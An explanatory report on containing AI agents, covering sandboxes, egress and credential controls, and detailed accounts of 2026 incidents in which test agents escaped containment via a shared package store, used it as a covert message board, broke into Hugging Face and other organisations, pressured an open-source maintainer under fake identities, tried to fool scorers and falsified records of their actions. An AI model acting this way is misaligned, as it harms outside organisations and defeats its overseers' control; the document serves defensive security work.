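# Containing AI agents: the security controls and organisational maturity required

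## What containment is and how it differs from ordinary security

Containing an AI agent means putting technical limits on what it can reach or change that hold whatever the agent decides to do and whoever is steering it. Most of the methods, such as isolated machines, narrow permissions and closed network routes, are familiar from the rest of computing. The agent running inside those limits is new, and so is the amount of access companies now give it. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes access sufficient to take down one of the company's internal services as routine for Claude. It says Anthropic's engineers would not have considered granting that access a year earlier.

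### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any program the agent can run, such as a web search, a calendar query or a shell (the command line from which a user can start almost any other program). The surrounding software is the harness, which some writers call the scaffold or the runtime.

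Pirch and colleagues follow a user's request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet through the loop. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the user's message, descriptions of the available tools and any remembered facts relevant to the task, such as where the user lives. The model processes this prompt and returns structured text that names the weather service and the details to send to it. The harness parses that text, calls the service and adds the result to the list of messages. The model then processes the longer list and returns a request to write to the spreadsheet file. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

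So the model never touches the weather service or the file directly. It acts only through software that other people wrote and can restrict, and containment depends on this. The same loop creates the best-known weakness of agents. The user's request, the tool descriptions and the text of a stranger's web page all end up in one list, and the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

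A harness that offers a shell gives the agent broad access, because a single command can start programs, open files and make network connections that the harness never detects. Engineers therefore run the agent's code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and processes. An agent escapes if it reaches a system that the sandbox was meant to block. Traffic leaving the sandbox is called egress, and engineers often control it with an allowlist, which permits traffic only to listed destinations. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove an identity to a system, and an agent that holds one can generally do whatever that identity is allowed to do. The sandbox, egress controls and credentials together determine the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do with its access.

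### Limits, tendencies and checks

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour towards what its developers and users intend, aims to reduce the likelihood, as do the written instructions and filters that developers put around a model. Anthropic says these measures shape only what the agent "tends to do".

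A model's tendency to resist attacks can be very strong. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. When an attacker made 100 attempts and adapted after each failure, the success rate rose to 5–6%. An agent that reads incoming email all day could plausibly face that many attempts.

Supervision means having a person or another model check what the agent does, either at each step or afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before each risky step. Users approved roughly 93% of the requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic has since offered a model that approves steps in the user's place, but it misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should catch.

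Containment removes an agent's ability to take a harmful action, so nobody has to predict the action or notice it happening. In an exercise that Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026, for example, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Training offered little protection because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Blocking the outgoing traffic or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft regardless of anyone's intentions.

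Containment can limit an agent's usefulness as well as the damage it can do. Claude's chat product runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where the agent can damage very little but also cannot open the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions. Containment also doesn't stop an agent from doing harm with the access it has been given. An agent that may write to a folder can ruin the folder, and one that may approve invoices can approve the wrong one. Training and supervision have to address those risks, which is why few people who work on the problem propose containment alone. A tight enough boundary does, however, let an agent work without someone approving each action.

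### Three sources of harm

Anthropic classifies the harm an agent can do by where it starts. One category is user misuse, in which the person in charge directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. That person may intend to cause damage, or may be an employee who wants to get round an annoying check or who runs a destructive command without understanding it.

Model misbehaviour covers harmful actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic is not sure that this risk will shrink as models improve, because stronger models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding a path to their goal that no one thought to forbid.

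External attackers work through the agent's tools, files or network connections. They may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the harness and its supporting software.

These categories can overlap. In the February exercise, an honest employee passed on an outsider's words, so the attack would count as external by motive and as user misuse by route. The overlap matters less for containment than for a filter or a training method, which has to recognise the specific problem. Keeping a credential out of the sandbox prevents it from leaking from there, whether the cause would have been a careless user, a model's unexpected workaround or a thief.

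*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, turns this into a general rule. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforcing every security rule outside the model. This approach applies whether or not the model is misaligned. Much of its appeal is that engineers can use it without first deciding how trustworthy the model is.

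### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson posed the underlying question in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on confidential data can be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson singled out leaks because, unlike wrong answers, they usually leave the customer no evidence.

Lampson sorted the leaks he could think of into storage that someone else can later read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels that nobody designed to carry information. For instance, a program could signal to an accomplice by making the whole computer run slower and faster. Total isolation, under which the confined program may call no other program, would close all of these channels. Lampson thought it quite impractical because it would forbid even ordinary requests to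 the operating system, since those can carry a message. He offered a weaker rule: any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. He also required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next.

Today's agents make both conditions hard to meet. Many keep memory files between sessions, and nearly all call shared services that nobody has examined closely enough to trust in Lampson's sense. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, after escaping through one such service, an internal store of software packages.

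Lampson's problem was narrower in one respect. He assumed that designers already knew well enough how to prevent unauthorised access, so he focused on leaks. Someone containing an agent also has to worry about damage to whatever the agent can write to, and about the agent gaining access it did not start with.

### What agents change

Lampson's service was also a fixed program, written before the customer ran it. Much of conventional security relies on that kind of assumption.

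| Conventional security usually assumes | An agent | Containment therefore needs |
|---|---|---|
| A program has a settled purpose, so its developer can list its permissions in advance | Chooses its actions at run time, from a task in plain language | Permissions that follow the task and change with it |
| Whoever holds valid access will mostly use it as intended | May use valid access for something nobody intended | Limits on what each credential can do, as well as on who holds it |
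| Instructions and data stay apart | Takes instructions from the pages, files and tool results it reads | Rules that hold outside the model |
| Obscure routes attract little effort | Keeps looking for another route when one is closed | Control of indirect routes as well as direct ones |
| Intruders work at human pace | Acts at machine speed | Automatic blocks, since an alarm that waits for a person may come too late |
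| Separate intruders rarely pool what they find | Can pass discoveries to other agents and combine small weaknesses | Separation between agents, and a view of weaknesses in combination |

The first row causes the most trouble in practice. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an agent with a phone app. The app's developer declares which permissions it needs, and an analyst can check them against the code. With an agent, there is only a sentence from the user. Suppose the sentence is "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", GitLab being a site where programmers track their work. The agent then needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. By then the model's context contains text that other people wrote, so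 it is no longer safe to work out the new permissions from it. Wiping the context would be secure, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned.

Misuse of valid access is an old security problem known as the "confused deputy", in which someone with fewer rights directs a program with broader ones. Agents are unusually vulnerable to it because they accept instructions in ordinary language from almost any source. The misuse is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic notes that when a document containing malicious instructions gets an agent to send data out, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

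The last three rows rest on thinner evidence, much of it from one event. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tells organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated intrusion needs continuous human direction, because agents can persist across tasks, share what they find and build on one another's progress. The agents in that incident were running with some safeguards switched off, and some of their tasks were probably impossible. In a later test, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and instructions that its customers get. The incident therefore shows that agents can behave this way, but it is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would.

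### Ordinary security, done strictly

Many people who work on containing agents think that most of the problem is not new. Anthropic's engineers point out that agents, though they may be a new category of software, still read files, open network connections and start processes, and that mature tools for limiting these actions have survived years of expert attack. In Anthropic's own products, these standard tools held, and the flaws were in what the company had built around them.

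Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, the harness to the kernel (the privileged core that mediates every request), and the tools to the requests. They tried 16 attacks on four open-source assistants, mostly in the default settings. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, the most popular, and seven succeeded against IronClaw, a rewrite with security as its main aim. None of the four kept one user's data separate from another's. Most of the missing defences were standard. For example, all four assistants checked file access at the same level of privilege as the code that handled incoming messages. Because the projects are young and the attacks were direct, the results show how much known practice the developers had left out, but not that known practice would be enough.

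OpenAI reached a similar view, concluding in its report that agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that three old principles remain as vital as ever. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access that its task needs. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot freely reach the rest. Strong authentication requires every person, program and device to prove its identity in a way that is hard to steal or forge. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies in four allied countries, also places agents within existing security frameworks, but warns that governance designed for people does not always transfer to agents.

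This view seems right about how to enforce limits but incomplete on how to choose them. Least privilege means granting only what the task needs, but someone still has to work out what that is when the task is stated in a sentence and revised along the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists reliably translating such sentences into enforceable rules as an open research problem. Using another model to do this brings back the weakness that containment was supposed to remove. As Christodorescu and colleagues observe, if a checker refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows.

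The word "strictly" also matters. Many organisations tolerate an old password in a script, an internal service that nobody has updated, or alerts that nobody reads until the next morning. They often get away with it, probably because human intruders have limited time and look elsewhere. OpenAI's report warns that agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. If so, the familiar principles still apply, but organisations can no longer tolerate the usual exceptions to them.

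A more radical objection is that a capable enough agent will break the containment itself, perhaps through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker when someone first exploits it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers with the Hugging Face case. The package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, which violated the old principle that every request must pass a check. In the paper's view, the failure therefore does not show that containment is inherently ineffective. That is fair, but the defence is a little too easy, since someone could name a principle that the implementation broke after almost any escape.

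The paper's argument is stronger when it compares explicit rules with a model's good behaviour. Engineers can read the rules, check them against a specification and tighten them. As long as the enforcement works, narrowing permissions never reopens something that was closed before, whereas retraining a model might. Explicit rules still don't make any single barrier unbreakable. After the incident, OpenAI advised assuming that every barrier can be broken and putting several independent controls behind each security objective, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once.

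## How containment failed at AI companies in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents they were running had acted against other people's computers. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. In Anthropic's most serious cases, the agents used a connection left open by accident, and the institute's agents used one the testers had deliberately given them. These cases are probably the best public evidence of how containment fails in practice, because the organisations described their own mistakes in some detail.

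### OpenAI's test environment

The OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability, so it turned off the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking work. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, did less.

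Each agent ran in its own container, with tools such as a shell and a browser but no direct route to the internet. Agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which fetched packages for them from public sources. Some workloads could also read web pages through a filtered cache. OpenAI says this setup balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. The setup still let agents send requests to a service that could itself send requests to the internet.

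### From the first notes to the outage

Agents first wrote a file to the package store on 20 April. In early May, some training tasks turned out to depend on files that the agents could not reach. On 8 May an agent tried and failed to get its missing files through the store, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note asking any agent with the file to upload it.

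Other agents came across such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. The agents could do this with the credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without any hacking. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, relying partly on what they had read on the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

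On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym turned their ordinary credential into an administrator credential. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop, and the agents continued for another week.

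The volume of the agents' activity brought the store down late on 4 July. Responders investigating on 5 July found an administrator account that the agents had created and plugins that let the agents run their own commands on the service. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day they had a rebuilt store running, had removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the routes they knew the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the communication between agents mattered.

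### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents regained internet access minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July. Later that day they set up a new message board in the rebuilt store, this time with messages written as folder names. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine that surrounded their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so it went through the package store instead.

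Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face access tokens exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's servers disclose their credentials, and later that day ran commands on those servers. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's private network and internal messaging. They had also proposed a change to the company's source code, but it was never merged.

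Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits a detection system that uses language models to separate real warnings from routine alerts. The company then used other models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack data because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company ran an open model on its own machines. It found that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but did not know which model the system used.

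OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its own research systems. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 secrets from a service that stores OpenAI's credentials, including some belonging to the monitoring tool, and had taken control of a host machine.

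On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day. The news site The Decoder counted at least a week between the first problematic behaviour and the point when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's later, fuller timeline, that realisation came twelve days after the first outside connection in July and almost ten weeks after the first note on the board.

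### The controls that failed

OpenAI's direct network block worked when an agent tested it on 9 July. But agents that could not open a connection themselves could get the package store to open one for them, and no outer control blocked the store's connections. Some of the flaws they used were zero-days, so OpenAI could not have patched them, but it could have limited where the store could connect. The repairs of 5 and 6 July restricted the kinds of request that agents could send to the store. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but the restriction had stopped working by 8 July. Closing the routes that agents have already found is a weak fix if the service behind them can still reach the internet.

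The shared credential gave every workload the same access to the store, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could read and write in the same places. It was also the starting point for the administrator access of 26 June. Removing it from new workloads did not separate the agents, though. OpenAI had invited two staff from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) points out that the July message board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and that the store was not designed to isolate one user's activity from another's. This suggests that the deeper fault was having every agent use one shared service, which giving each agent its own credential would not have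 corrected on its own.

The unpatched host contributed to the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, but not to the Hugging Face intrusion. It was running a version of the Linux kernel with a recent but publicly documented flaw. Agents found the published exploit, adapted it and took over the machine, from which they could move to others. This is the most ordinary of the failures, and a company with a strict patching schedule might have avoided it. However, even careful organisations take some time to patch, and agents can use a published flaw as soon as they read about it.

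At least three groups of people had seen signs of trouble by 5 July. An internal team saw the message board in May, the on-call staff saw the board and the network scanning in June, and the outage responders found an administrator-level compromise in July. Each group dealt with what it had seen. The 27 June decision to let the run continue is the hardest to defend in hindsight, because the on-call staff had understood what the agents were doing. Network scanning is roughly what one expects from an agent in a hacking test, which may be why the alert did not seem urgent. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also observes that novel agent behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security incidents, so the people who notice it may not know who should handle it.

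The clean-up was incomplete, a failure familiar from conventional incident response. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package store used to sign its administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone could read. They used it to regain administrator access without having to break in by the original route or keep a hidden program running.

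Rebuilding the server also left the model unchanged. The research agents that set up the July message board had gone through training while the earlier board and the internet route were open. OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded agents for probing the infrastructure around them or using improvised channels to talk to other agents. A human intruder would also remember what had worked, but a company doesn't normally let an intruder back into its network two days later, as OpenAI did with the model.

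Some controls would probably have held despite the zero-days. The defenders had several opportunities to stop the agents, which could succeed only if the defenders missed most of those opportunities. The message board, the ignored warnings, the old kernel and the leftover keys involved no unknown flaw. Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended that run's access to the store, and a proper investigation at that point might well have led OpenAI to close the service before July.

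### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, despite many attempts. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI considers them a significant factor in leading agents to probe their sandbox. Some may be impossible because the software flaw that the agent must exploit does not allow the attack. An agent with an impossible task keeps trying after it has run out of legitimate approaches, when only illegitimate ones remain.

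OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, and found that agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The effects of time and task difficulty are hard to separate, because agents on unsolved tasks are also the most likely to use up their budgets. Either way, the design of the test affected how hard the agents tried to get around its containment, which a security team would miss if it looked only at the containment controls.

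The agents also cooperated on an unusual scale. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in these runs never joined. Even so, a containment plan that considers agents one at a time would have missed what 700 agents could do together.

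OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that proved success. They did not simply submit the codes, because they had wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR's reading fits this detail better, since an agent that already has the answer gains little by stealing it. The dispute matters little for containment, because blocking the same route would have stopped either plan, but it matters to anyone who hopes to prevent a repeat by hiding the answers more carefully.

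### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. The company began on 23 July, found signs of internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs led to break-ins at three outside organisations.

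None of these agents escaped. They were doing exercises, in a test environment built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was live. Neither knew this until the review. Nobody had told Claude which systems were in scope either, so the only limit on where it could search was the false statement that it had no internet access.

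In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke in, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

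A fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The original review had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and nothing else as severe.

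Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had mistaken the real internet for part of the simulation. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the environment was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most replays.

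The revised account makes the alignment problem look worse, but it doesn't weaken the case for containment. Anthropic still believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A check of every network path before the tests began would probably have found the open connection. This was a very basic omission compared with the chain of flaws that OpenAI's agents had to find and combine, and it lasted from at least January to July.

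### Access on purpose at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven different models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, agents in ten of those runs went beyond the test and took 19 separate actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, the company's own model, took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

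AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters, because it wanted to see what a capable attacker could do and the agents needed to download tools. The agents did not break out of their virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this deliberate access with the company's own July cases, where a misconfiguration had opened the connection.

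In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. After the maintainer refused, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. Another agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. As in the OpenAI case, agents in separate sandboxes were meeting in a place they could all reach, this time a public website.

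AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The team stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, a much faster response than OpenAI's in June. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and says that in several cases this depended on an alert person rather than on any technical barrier.

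AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk when models were weaker. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. This seems to be the lesson from this case that applies most widely, since many organisations will have given an agent a permission that was reasonable at the time and not reviewed it since.

Some of these failures also involved blocked tasks. In a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as though the agent could not succeed within the rules. Two of Anthropic's incidents began when Claude could not reach its intended target, and in the January case the model had been unable to abort its task. This pattern suggests that blocked tasks may lead agents to misbehave, but AISI warns against relying on it too heavily, because some of its agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the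 task properly.

### Smaller cases found later

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents, this time from internal use as well as testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

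IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a news agency report, describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a local police department's website to send a tip about a homicide, in which it said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. A firewall would not treat this as an attack, because an agent with permission to browse the web can generally fill in forms, and a made-up witness statement travels over the same connection as a legitimate enquiry.

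Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins. A White House statement quoted by IANS dates the discovery to late September and says the activity had already stopped, so Anthropic learned of it from old records, too late to interrupt it. On 9 September, Anthropic had said that its search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The later discovery does not contradict that statement, which did not rule out milder cases.

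### Sorting the cases

An escape, a misconfiguration and a misuse of permitted access can all end with an agent in someone else's system, but they require different responses. An organisation needs further barriers to stop an agent that breaks through the first. To catch misconfigurations, it needs to check that each barrier is actually in place. When an agent misuses permitted access, the barrier has worked as designed, and its designers have to decide whether to grant less access.

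| Case | What the agents did | Type | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from May: message board | Exchanged notes through a package store, using the credential OpenAI had given them | Misuse of permitted access | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May |
| OpenAI, 8–13 July: Hugging Face | Broke through the package store to the internet, then into Hugging Face | Escape | Hugging Face |
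| OpenAI, 19 July: its own infrastructure | Took over a host machine and read stored credentials | Escape | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| Anthropic: four incidents in cyber tests | Attacked outside organisations over a connection left open by mistake | Misconfiguration | Anthropic, in later reviews |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Targeted real people and an open-source project over the internet access they had | Misuse of permitted access | AISI's general security monitoring |
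| Anthropic, October disclosure | Submitted forms, ran commands on a server and got round limits on data and web access | Mostly misuse of permitted access | Anthropic, in late September |

The three categories can overlap. An agent that uses a link shortener to get past a limit in its web tool has broken a restriction, and one could also call that a very small escape. OpenAI's agents moved from what may look like the mildest category, misuse of permitted access, to the worst, escape. They began by leaving notes with a credential they were allowed to use, and the notes later helped them find the way out.

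### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Anthropic's and AISI's figures measure different things, so their incident rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found incidents in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, and in 21% of the Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and only break-ins qualified as incidents. AISI tested agents on a hard task with the internet open, and counted any out-of-scope action against real people or organisations. Its runs were also not independent, since later agents picked up accounts that an earlier one had left.

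Differences in opportunity probably explain much of the gap. When Anthropic built a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. So a behaviour can be very rare across all of a company's runs but common in the few where the agent's task is blocked and it has a way around the block. Nobody has published how often those conditions occur together in ordinary use. Nearly all the serious cases also came from hacking tests with safeguards turned off, so they are a poor guide to how an agent that books travel or edits spreadsheets would behave.

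The number of known incidents depends heavily on who looked and how. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had published, and found its fourth case only because METR needed transcripts. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 therefore partly reflects increased searching, and some of the incidents were months old by then. An AI company that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have searched its records.

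Outside investigators can correct some of this, though the first attempt was limited. Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from what they published. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI handled its response. The transcripts were too long and too numerous for people to read, so the researchers relied on AI agents to read most of them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, the agents under investigation had falsified the record of some of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

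## Limiting the agent's tasks, permissions and credentials

The AI Security Institute gave its agents open internet access when models were weaker, and was slow to review that decision. An organisation can only review access it has recorded, so containment starts with a list of agents and what each one is allowed to do.

### From a list of agents to a list of permissions

The first step is to find every agent in use, including any that employees have installed on their own laptops. Each agent then needs an owner and a job, stated narrowly enough that a stranger could tell whether a given action belongs to it. "Help the finance team" is too vague for that, while "match supplier invoices to purchase orders and pay the ones that match" is specific enough. The owner next lists everything the agent can read, change and send, and removes whatever the job does not need. For an invoice agent, the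 result might look like this:

| | The job needs | The job does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Incoming invoices, purchase orders, the list of approved suppliers | The rest of the finance mailbox, contracts, payroll |
| Change | The status of an invoice, the payment queue | Suppliers' bank details, the purchase orders themselves |
| Send | Payment instructions to the company's bank, queries to approved suppliers | Email to any other address, requests to other websites |

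The owner also has to check permissions in combination. Updating a supplier's bank details is routine, but an agent that can also make payments can redirect any payment to a new account. Permission to read needs as much care as permission to write, because anything the agent reads may contain injected instructions and may later leak through whatever the agent can send.

Some permissions can be narrowed rather than removed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can open a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The third option still lets the agent damage a file by overwriting it, so the user also needs backups.

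*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on two proprietary agent products for which nobody had drawn up such a list. IBM researchers carried out the attacks in 2025, with permission. One product was an assistant that diagnoses bugs in a customer's code. After taking over its container, the researchers could reach cloud storage that held copies of other code repositories registered with the service. The other let users build chatbots, and its containers held certificates, details of internal services and data left over from earlier runs.

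The bug-fixing assistant did have an allowlist of shell commands. Its developers built it from commands the agent often used in benchmark tests, and some of those commands could start other programs. A record of what an agent has used doesn't show what its job needs, or everything each permission allows. Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, but both had gone through a company's normal development and review.

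Lists also go out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend a registry that ties each agent's identity to an approved role and is regularly checked against the agents actually running. They would refuse access to any agent or key missing from the registry. That rule probably does the most to keep the registry accurate, because an unregistered agent doesn't work until somebody registers it.

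### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

The registry comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

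Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool can use that access to approve payments. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system, for instance if it checks permissions only at start-up. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as blocking security updates because it has been told to keep a server running. Structural risks come from the links between agents and tools, because one agent's mistake can become another's input. Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and the logs do not show which one caused it.

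The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest extending access and autonomy in phases, and withdrawing both after failures. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since the organisation might be able to simplify or drop the task instead. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

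Agents are already used in ways that go beyond the first part of this advice. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and Anthropic's engineers routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The advice is more useful as a guide to the order in which agents take on work, starting with tasks where mistakes do little damage. A task's risk also depends on the agent's access. For example, an agent that summarises invoices poses a greater risk if it can also pay them.

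Reversibility is easier to apply, because the owner can check whether someone could undo what the agent does with each permission. For example, nobody can recall an email once a supplier has read it. If the agent only writes drafts, which a person can then delete or send, the organisation keeps most of the benefit without letting the agent take the irreversible step.

### Credentials that expire with the task

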